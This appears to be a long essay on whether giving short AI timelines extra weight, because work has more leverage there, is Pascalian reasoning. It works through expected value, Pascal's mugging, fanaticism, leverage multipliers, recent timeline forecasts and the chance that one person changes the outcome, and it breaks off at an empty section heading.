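# Is it Pascalian to prioritise short AI timelines because work matters more there?

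## What the leverage argument and Pascal's mugging say

People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do not know when the systems they worry about will arrive, but what they should do now depends on the date. Suppose a researcher has to choose between writing a detailed plan for reducing risk with safety techniques that engineers can already use, which will pay off within two years, and running a programme that draws students into the field, which needs about ten years before its graduates hold influential posts. If AI transforms the world in two years, the student programme comes too late. If that takes fifteen years, the plan may be out of date long before anyone needs it.

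The researcher could choose by asking which future is more likely. Her AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some milestone. That milestone might be transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. If she puts most of her probability on later dates, the student programme seems like the better choice.

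According to the leverage argument, a short timeline deserves more weight in a researcher's decision than its probability alone gives it, because a month of work does more good if transformative AI is two or three years away than if it is decades away. Leverage is the good that a given unit of work can be expected to do if a particular timeline turns out to be true. *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario*, a question posted to an online forum, explains that if AI comes soon, the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, will still be small and will have made little progress, so easy gains will remain. The post also notes that the argument fails unless extra work yields less and less as the total grows.

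*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether work has more leverage when time is short. It accepts the two usual reasons for thinking so, that fewer people are working on the short scenarios and that the risk of AI systems seizing control is greater in them. But longer timelines leave more time for money, staff and understanding to accumulate. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future it protects is a good one, and Forethought expects a greater danger of extreme concentration of power on short timelines but more influence for authoritarian states on long ones. Leverage also depends on who is doing the work. Someone who can do skilled work today may well have the most leverage on short timelines, while a funder needs time to spend large sums well.

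If the leverage argument holds for the researcher, a scenario she thinks unlikely can determine what she does with her career, because her work would matter much more in that scenario. To critics this looks like a known problem in decision theory, in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff overrides everything else.

### Expected value

The leverage argument and Pascal's mugging both rely on expected value theory as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. On this theory, one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*).

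The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs one dollar to play and has an equal chance of returning nothing or three dollars. The game is worth 0 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 dollars on average, which is 50 cents more than it costs, so someone who values money at face value should play. If the larger prize were two dollars, the game would be worth exactly its price, and playing would be no better or worse than declining.

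For the researcher, the outcomes are timeline scenarios and the values are what her work would achieve in each, so the weight she should give a scenario is its probability multiplied by her leverage in it. Few people object to this rule when the numbers are of ordinary size, but it sets no minimum probability below which a scenario can be ignored. Halving a probability and doubling the payoff leaves the expected value unchanged, however often one repeats the step. Gregory Lewis gives an extreme example in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, where a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ units of value has the same expected value as 10²⁰ units for certain. Hardly anyone would treat those two as equivalent when making a decision.

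### The mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this discomfort with a short dialogue. A mugger stops the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a trade. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger promises to bring him double that amount tomorrow, or ten times as much. Pascal declines. He then puts the chance that the man would keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, and the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly replies that a stranger is far less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100, since he probably does not own that much.

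The mugger then offers happiness instead of money. He claims magical powers with which he can grant any finite amount of happiness, and Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The mugger asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make that night, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. If Pascal makes a mistake, it is this answer, because it commits him to a probability before he hears the promise. He can no longer use the reply that worked against the offer of 20,000 livres.

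The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two men call 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, at a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, also has an expected value of 1 util, so trading the wallet for it would be fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which at the same probability has an expected value of 100 utils. That is 99 more than the wallet is worth, or "nearly 100" as the mugger puts it. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

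Before the calculation, Pascal had agreed that doubling the number of happy days always doubles their value, with no upper limit. He had also said that he is not averse to risk and does not discount happiness for coming later. If extra days added less and less value and the total levelled off, the mugger would at some point have nothing better to offer.

The historical Pascal made a different argument. His wager, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, is that one should live as a believer because the reward, if God exists, is infinite. If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of ∞ × p plus some finite amount. This is infinite for every ordinary p above zero, while the expected value of wagering against God is finite, so the size of p doesn't affect the comparison. The best-known objection is that the same reasoning supports every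 other religion that promises an infinite reward, including mutually exclusive ones. Others doubt that infinite value makes sense. Rejecting infinite values would not rescue the man in the alley, because the mugger insists that his powers are finite. The size of the probability does matter in the mugging, but the mugger has a way to make up for a low one.

Bostrom credits the name to an earlier blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), which imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987. With three, the number is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and the number in the threat, with four, is far larger.

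Yudkowsky's argument relies on formal versions of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe, the stranger can hugely increase the number of lives threatened while making the threat only slightly less probable. Yudkowsky thought that most people would dismiss the stranger, but worried that an AI built to follow such a formula strictly would not. He wrote that he had no satisfactory answer.

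*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who lowers the probability as the promise grows. He gives a schedule instead of naming odds in advance, and puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The expected value of any promise then stays below one millionth of a day, however large x becomes, so no single promise is worth his wallet. The mugger responds by producing a boss who, for any offer of x days, has arranged for 2ˣ further muggers to make the same silent promise. Pascal's expected value then grows without limit again. He can choose a steeper schedule, but when the mugger asks what reason he has for it, other than the wish to keep his wallet, he admits that he has none. The case therefore depends on whether the probability falls at least as fast as the payoff rises, and whether anyone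 has independent grounds for the rate at which it falls.

### Fanaticism and timidity

The view that leads Pascal to hand over his wallet is called fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that for any finite good v and any probability ε above zero, some finite good V is large enough that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness. Its opposite is timidity, the view that a slight drop in the probability of a payoff can sometimes outweigh any increase in its size. More precisely, however strictly one defines "slight", there is a finite payoff x and a pair of nearly equal probabilities such that getting x with the higher probability is no worse than getting any finite payoff with the lower one. A timid person might refuse to give up a thousandth of their chance of a long and happy life, even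 if doing so would make the life on offer a million times longer. Beckstead and Thomas use a series of ever riskier deals to show that anyone who rejects both views must deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

Expected value theory leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. For any sure good and any nonzero probability p, some payoff is then worth more than 1/p times the sure good, so a chance p of that payoff has a higher expected value than the sure good. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal accepts unbounded value near the start, which already commits him to fanaticism before the mugger mentions magic.

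This does not by itself refute anything. Bostrom wrote the dialogue as a reduction to absurdity, but Wilkinson defends fanaticism on the ground that its rivals have worse implications, and he acknowledges the uncomfortable cases. In one of them, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Even if that chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, expected value theory would favour the research. Wilkinson adds that the same holds for a finite number of lives, if it is large enough. The charge that an argument is Pascalian therefore has force for people who think Pascal should have kept his wallet, but gives no reason for concern to a reader who fully accepts Wilkinson's view.

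### Three meanings of "Pascalian"

Even those people use the word loosely. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes mistakenly apply the term to any choice with very high stakes, whatever the probability. Careful users still mean at least three different things by it. Each meaning can serve as a test, which an argument fails if it has the suspect feature.

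The difference-making test concerns the chance that this particular action changes the outcome, not the chance that the danger is real. These can differ greatly, as the title of Thornley (2026), *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, suggests ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). The researcher may think it quite likely that transformative AI arrives soon and goes badly, and still doubt that her plan would alter the result. An argument fails this test if the chance of altering the result is tiny. How small counts as tiny is a separate question, because people act on small probabilities every day without being called dupes. Lewis gives the example of airline pilots, who rehearse engine failures although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours.

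An argument fails the escalation test if its conclusion depends on a payoff that its advocate can raise without limit. One can check for this by lowering the probability a thousandfold and seeing whether the advocate can raise the payoff to compensate. Bostrom's mugger would promise a thousand times as many happy days, whereas an honest bookmaker could not raise the prize, because it is fixed.

Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes two cases that separate these two complaints. In the first, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and she promises to release it in exchange for pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He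 would refuse the man and pay the warlord. Some people he spoke to thought it permissible to refuse both, though even they found a duty to pay the man harder to accept. The warlord's offer fails the difference-making test because snow at dawn in Los Angeles is extremely unlikely, but it passes the escalation test because the number of children who need the medicine is fixed.

Kaczmarek's own explanation is that snow in Los Angeles fits his understanding of how the world works, while working magic would force him to scrap it. Under the related evidence test, an argument fails if no real evidence supports its probability. One reader of Lewis's post proposed reserving the word "Pascalian" for such probabilities, which somebody has more or less made up and which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On that proposal, a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction by tracking asteroids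 would not be Pascalian if good statistical models of asteroid impacts supported the figure, and one should act on it at face value.

An argument can fail one of these tests and pass the others. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub tries to persuade Pascal to buy him a pint, using plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. The chance that the pint matters to humanity is still infinitesimal, so the argument fails the difference-making test, but its premises are much more credible than a mugger's claim to come from the Seventh Dimension. Conversely, someone who puts the odds of success at one in ten because no better number comes to mind has no evidence for that number, but he isn't relying on a tiny probability.

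The three tests raise three questions about the leverage argument. The first is how likely a single person's work is to change the outcome if AI comes soon. The second is whether there is any ceiling on the multipliers, the factors by which leverage on short timelines is said to exceed leverage on longer ones, or whether an advocate can keep adding more until the conclusion follows. The third is what supports the estimates of leverage, which rest largely on judgement. Forethought presents its own estimates in a rough research note, with less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The following sections work out how much weight the argument would give to short timelines, then apply the tests.

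## Calculating how much weight short timelines get

To put the leverage argument into numbers, the researcher needs two figures for each scenario. One is P(t), the probability that transformative AI arrives in period t. The other is L(t), her leverage if it does. Dividing the product of the two by the total for all scenarios turns it into a share:

weight of t = P(t) × L(t) ÷ Σ P(s) × L(s)

The sum runs over every scenario s, so the weights add up to 100%. Leverage appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so only its ratios matter. The calculation requires an estimate that a month of research does, say, three times as much good in one scenario as in another, but not an estimate of how much good it does in absolute terms. If leverage is the same in every scenario, it cancels out and the weights equal the probabilities.

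Suppose the researcher gives a 20% probability to transformative AI within three years and 80% to later dates, and thinks her work does three times as much good if AI comes soon. Multiplying probability by value gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the short scenario and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the long one. The short scenario therefore gets 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 43%, of the weight in her decision, although she thinks it is only a quarter as likely as the long one.

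The 43% is the weight the short scenario gets, not its probability, and she still believes that AI will probably take longer than three years. If she told a colleague that her timeline was "43% within three years", and he applied the same multiplier again, the short scenario would end up with 69% of the weight. Anyone who uses someone else's timeline therefore needs to know whether that person has already adjusted it for leverage.

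### Reasons for higher leverage

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) gives two reasons why work has more leverage on short timelines, both condensed from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. First, the problem is more neglected on short timelines, because longer ones give more people, including world leaders, time to take it up. Second, work is easier to target if AI comes soon, because people can already make a fair guess at which countries and companies would build it, which general techniques they would use and which politicians would be in office. All of that is harder to guess for 2040. Levin adds that a risk may be easier to work on when it is immediate and concrete.

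Advocates of short-timeline work also point to the greater danger of an AI takeover if timelines are short. Some expect work aimed at short timelines to keep most of its value if AI comes later, whereas a ten-year project is worth little if AI comes in two years. This last claim is about how one project performs across several scenarios, not about how much leverage the short scenario offers. It therefore belongs in the project's expected value, which is the sum over t of P(t) multiplied by what the project would achieve given t.

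A researcher who tailors her work to one company and one technique benefits from easier targeting only if she has guessed both correctly. If she gives 20% to AI arriving soon, 50% to that company building it and 40% to that technique, the scenario her work addresses has a probability of 4%, not 20%. So she can't multiply the full benefit of targeting by 20%. She has to either lower the multiplier to allow for the chance that she guessed wrong, or use a smaller P(t).

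### How leverage depends on the level of risk

Danger raises leverage only up to a point. Extra work has little left to fix if the world is almost certain to come through safely, and it is very unlikely to be enough if catastrophe is almost certain. Similarly, one more vote is most likely to matter in a close election. One proposed formula that fits this pattern makes leverage proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe if AI arrives in the period in question.

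The formula follows from an assumption about how work reduces risk. Let x measure how well prepared the world is, and suppose that risk falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as preparation improves:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + eˣ)

When x is 0, the risk is 50%. It approaches 100% as x falls and 0% as x rises. The slope of the curve is

dp/dx = −eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)²

and because 1 − p equals eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ), this slope is just −p(1 − p). A small piece of work that raises x by an amount δ therefore lowers the risk by about δ × p(1 − p).

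The assumption is easier to judge when stated in odds. On a logistic curve, a given improvement in preparation cuts the odds of catastrophe, p ÷ (1 − p), by the same fraction whatever the starting risk. But that cut removes more percentage points of risk in the middle of the curve than at either end. For example, a large programme that cut the odds by 1% would lower a 50% risk by about 0.25 percentage points, a 10% or 90% risk by about 0.09 points, and a 1% risk by about 0.01 points. These reductions are about 1% of p − p², which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 50%.

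Two simpler rules give too much weight to extreme scenarios. Some people plan around the futures in which humanity survives, because they think nothing they do matters in the others. This weights each scenario by P(t) × (1 − p), which favours the safest scenarios, where extra work is least necessary. Weighting by P(t) × p favours the most hopeless ones. If three equally likely scenarios have risks of 5%, 50% and 95%, planning for survival gives them 63%, 33% and 3% of the weight, and planning for catastrophe reverses the order. Weighting by P(t) × p(1 − p) gives the middle scenario about 72% and the other two about 14% each.

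This means that the greater danger of short timelines can either strengthen or weaken the leverage argument. Someone who puts the risk at 50% if AI comes soon and 10% if it comes later gets a multiplier of 0.25 ÷ 0.09, or about 2.8, from danger alone. A pessimist who puts them at 90% and 50% gets 0.09 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.36. Both think short timelines are riskier, but the pessimist should treat the extra danger as a reason to work on longer ones.

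Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, an advocate cannot raise leverage without limit by describing the short scenario as more and more dangerous, whereas Bostrom's mugger faced no such limit. The ratio between two scenarios can still be large, but only if the advocate claims that longer timelines are almost perfectly safe or almost perfectly hopeless. If the short-timeline risk is 50%, a multiplier of 99 from this source alone would require a long-timeline risk of about 0.25%, which few people who work on AI risk would accept. The limit does not apply to δ, the amount by which a unit of work improves preparation, which is where neglectedness and easier targeting enter the formula.

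Nobody has measured how risk responds to work, and the logistic curve is a convenient guess. If safety depended on one technical problem that researchers either solve or fail to solve, risk would fall in a single step, and leverage would depend on how close they were to the solution. The formula also treats survival as equally valuable in every scenario, which Forethought disputes. The general shape still seems robust, with little leverage at the extremes and more in between.

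### A worked example

Levin applies the weighting rule to someone choosing between a master's degree in public policy, lasting from January 2027 to December 2028, and an entry-level policy job that starts immediately. He assumes that the degree would make this person 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036, that it would have no benefit after that because the rest of their CV would matter more, and that their effectiveness would otherwise stay constant.

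If a planner considers only a median date for transformative AI, here the end of 2033, the job and the degree come out equal. The job allows seven years of work before then, and the degree leaves five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is also worth seven. Levin then follows the philosopher Toby Ord's advice to plan with a whole distribution of dates. He divides the future into four-year periods that roughly match presidential terms, and the degree comes out slightly ahead.

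Levin next asks what share of "decision importance" falls in each period, rather than when AI will reach some milestone. He does this because the decisions that do most to shape AI's effects will be spread over time. Governments and companies have probably made some of them already. They will make others shortly before or after somebody builds a system that could threaten human survival, and if humanity avoids that danger, people will still have to decide how to use AI's abilities. Greenblatt's estimates show how far the timing of decision importance can differ from the arrival of AI. As Levin reports them, Greenblatt puts roughly a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research and development by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031, but places only about 15% of decision importance before 2029.

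On Greenblatt's shares, the degree is more clearly the better choice, because the years after graduation matter more than the two years spent on it. The last step is to adjust for leverage. Levin gives the period before 2029 a multiplier of 3 and the period after 2036 a multiplier of one third, both relative to 2029–2036.

| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
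| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Dividing each product by their total, 103.3, gives the last column. The period before 2029, which had the smallest share of importance, now has the largest weight. The choice also reverses, and Levin concludes that it is better to reach the fire at once "with a less powerful hose".

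A rough reconstruction of the comparison, offered as an illustration, shows how little it takes to produce this reversal. Ignore the years after 2036, when the degree makes no difference. Without leverage, the job can influence 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance, and the degree 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With a multiplier of 3 on the first period, the job scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. The two are level when the multiplier is 1.2. Anyone who accepts the other assumptions and thinks that work before 2029 does even a quarter more good than work in the following eight years should take the job. (This slightly favours the job, because it supposes that a new employee could influence all the decisions made before 2029, including those from late 2026.)

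The weights themselves are much more sensitive to the multiplier. If the multiplier is 1 instead of 3, and the later discount of one third is unchanged, the period before 2029 gets about 20% of the weight. If it is 10, the period gets 72%. With a multiplier of 1 and no later discount, the period gets its original 15%. So the difference between 3 and 10 matters a great deal to someone dividing a budget among the periods, although the person considering a degree can ignore it.

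Levin based his multipliers on an internal survey that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He crudely adapted the median answers to a slightly different question, and says the multipliers may be totally wrong. He finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. Far less evidence therefore supports the leverage half of the calculation than the timeline half, which matters to whether the argument passes the evidence test.

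Levin's multiplier and his table also differ slightly in what they cover. He describes the 3 as a multiplier for pre-2029 worlds, which suggests worlds where AI arrives before 2029. But his table sorts decisions by date, and a decision that lawmakers take in 2028 could matter a great deal in a world where AI arrives in 2031. Neglectedness applies to early decisions as well as to worlds where AI arrives early, since few people are working on the problem in 2027 whenever AI comes. Danger applies only to those worlds, because the risk depends on when AI arrives and not on when somebody takes a decision about it.

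He doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree, and he is unsure whether the AI safety field as a whole is far from the allocation his weights imply. He also regards a degree as one of the more flexible investments in a longer timeline. It does worse on neglectedness, but it becomes quite useful if transformative AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research designed for a distant scenario also does worse on neglectedness, and it has the further disadvantage of relying on speculation about a world that may look very different from today's.

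### The break-even multiplier

A more general version of the calculation asks how large a multiplier has to be before a short timeline dominates. Let p now stand for the probability of the short scenario, and let m be the ratio of leverage in that scenario to average leverage in all the others. The short scenario's weight is

pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

It reaches one half when pm = 1 − p, so the break-even multiplier is

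m = (1 − p) ÷ p

The short scenario gets half the weight when the multiplier for how much more work matters there equals the odds against it. The multiplier acts on the odds in the same way that evidence does in Bayes' rule. If the odds are 4 to 1 against the short scenario, a multiplier of 4 gives it half the weight, and a multiplier of 36 gives it 90%.

| Probability of the short scenario | Multiplier for half the weight | Multiplier for 90% of the weight |
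|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 35% | 1.9 | 17 |
| 25% | 3 | 27 |
| 20% | 4 | 36 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| One in a million | about 1 million | about 9 million |

For probabilities between 20% and 50%, ordinary arguments can support the multipliers in the middle column. Someone could defend a factor of 3 or 4 by estimating how many people will be working on AI safety in 2035. At 25%, Levin's multiplier of 3 gives the short scenario half the weight if leverage is equal at all later dates. The 1% row requires a much larger multiplier, but even that may be possible, since the number of people working on a problem can grow a hundredfold over a few decades. In the last row, a person who lets a one-in-a-million scenario determine her plans must believe that her efforts are a million times more valuable there than elsewhere, and she would need extraordinary grounds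 for that belief.

The weight at which a decision changes can be well below or above half, though half is a convenient benchmark. In the choice about the master's degree, the job becomes as good as the degree when the years before 2029 have only about 24% of the weight. If the alternative to the job were a project that would do great good on a long timeline and none on a short one, even 60% might not justify giving up the project.

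The table also shows how much more leverage a narrower scenario requires. By betting on one company and one technique, the researcher lowered her scenario's probability from 20% to 4%, which raises the break-even multiplier from 4 to 24. She would need six times as much leverage as before to justify the same share of her effort.

### Current forecasts

Which row of the table applies depends on what forecasters expect, and they are often forecasting different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the date when an AI system has some ability, the date when it affects the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how events turn out. The point of no return matters most to the leverage argument, because work stops being useful then. Most published forecasts are about abilities, which are easier to define.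 Two people who agree about the future can also give different dates, if one is forecasting the automation of AI research and the other the automation of every job.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For that second milestone, the break-even multiplier is between about 1.9 and 0.5. At 65%, the short scenario would keep half the weight even if work did only about half as much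 good there as elsewhere.

Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Most of their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, while one based on staff members' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their fuller model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given a speed-up this large by November less than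 a 4% chance.

Other forecasts from the same month are slightly less confident. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

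These forecasts are not independent. METR's report prompted many of them, so if its estimate is badly wrong, several would have to change together. Some also assume that nobody slows AI down. For example, someone might give the short scenario a 50% chance if there is no slowdown, and think there is a 1 in 4 chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. Their overall probability is then 37.5%, and the break-even multiplier rises from 1 to about 1.7. That change is modest, but most of the recent news has moved people in the opposite direction.

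A more useful test is to apply the multiplier to the probabilities of a sceptic about short timelines, such as Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. Both told Patel that this difference is not huge. With a multiplier of 3, Erdil would give the short scenario about 43% of the weight and Kokotajlo would give it at least 75%. They would still plan differently, but neither could treat the short scenario as a remote possibility.

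Ord's distribution, which he set out earlier in 2026, is broader still. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. That leaves 10% on each side, so he gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and he puts the chance within five years at about 1 in 5. At 10%, a three-year scenario would get half the weight with a multiplier of 9 and 25% with Levin's multiplier of 3.

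| Forecaster | Milestone and period | Probability | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35–65% | 1.9–0.5 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | over 50% | below 1 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, in 2027 | somewhat under 50% | somewhat above 1 |
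| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | 33% | 2 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development, by September 2028 | 25% | 3 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | 20% | 4 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI, within three years | 10% | 9 |

The longest timelines among recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.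 The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

The survey gives no probability for the next two or three years, but a rough estimate is possible. Multiplying the 25% chance by 2039 by the 80% chance that it happens this century gives about 20%. Spreading that evenly over the 13 years from 2026 puts roughly 5% in the first three, for a break-even multiplier of about 19. The true figure may well be lower, since the experts probably put less probability on the earliest years. If it were ten times lower, the break-even multiplier would be about 200. These figures are illustrations calculated from medians, and nobody on the panel has endorsed them.

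The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the survey panel, gives a figure of 23% for a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. This is the share of panellists whom the experts expect to choose that scenario as the closest match to reality, not the probability of rapid progress, so it can't supply the missing number. The institute revised the post after readers pointed out the problem with its wording.

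The survey's dates may be too late as a guide to transformative AI. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. The definition is also demanding, because a system that had taken over AI research would not qualify if it still failed in a handful of occupations. AI was also already close to one of the panel's nearer-term forecasts. The median expert expected that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute itself reports that METR put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

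Other forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and so did Todd himself. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a good reason to raise the lowest estimates, though 18 months of improving capabilities can't show when AI will transform civilisation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable. It placed AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion.

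Finding a really low number requires going back to a forecasting tournament whose participants stopped updating their answers in October 2022. They estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the mugging dialogue, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 1%, the experts as a group 3%, and the five specialists in the field 9%. Even 1% is 100 trillion times larger than the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gives the mugger in the dialogue. Someone who still held the 1% estimate and applied a multiplier of 3 would give the short scenario about 3% of the weight.

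## Estimating the chance that one person's work changes the outcome

The weights depend only on ratios of leverage, so they are the same whether the researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a quadrillion. To apply the difference-making test, she needs an estimate of the chance itself.

### A likely disaster and an unlikely rescue

People who defend AI safety work against the charge of Pascalian reasoning often reply that the danger is not improbable. Thornley thinks this reply fails because the probability that matters is the chance that your action changes the outcome. In Thornley's illustration, God will flip a coin at the end of time, and everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at "1 in a bajillion",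 and he points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

That answer gives you no reason to pay. If q is the probability that the stranger controls the coin, paying him lowers the chance of hell from 50% to 50% × (1 − q), a reduction of q/2. Even if hell were otherwise certain, the reduction would be only q. One reader found the story too strange to reason about, but conceded that the offer would still be a mugging if God's coin were replaced by an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth.

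Forecasts of near-term AI have the same limitation. Someone who answers the Pascalian charge by saying that AI will probably transform the world by 2028 still hasn't shown how likely a particular person is to change the outcome.

### Individuals and societies

Another reader replied that people who mention the high risk are usually arguing about what a government, or the whole world, should do. They assume that large-scale action could greatly reduce the risk, in which case a high risk is enough to answer the charge of Pascalian reasoning. Thornley accepted this for governments, but he had mostly heard the argument used to reassure individuals who worried that someone was talking them into a career. He thinks it very doubtful that a high risk of catastrophe gives one person a good chance of averting it.

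The case for action by a whole society doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. His baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

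On those assumptions, the spending would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, which gives the whole programme about a 1 in 300 chance of preventing extinction. That figure is illustrative, because Jones assumed how effective the spending would be and nobody has measured it. He finds that society should spend nothing in some scenarios where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

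An employee of a government with a 1 in 300 chance of changing the outcome can't infer her own chance from that figure alone. Some people think she can rely on the government's figure because many small contributions add up, but whether they are right depends on how one should treat small probabilities in general. Her own chance still matters to anyone who doubts that she can rely on the group's.

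### Four degrees of separation

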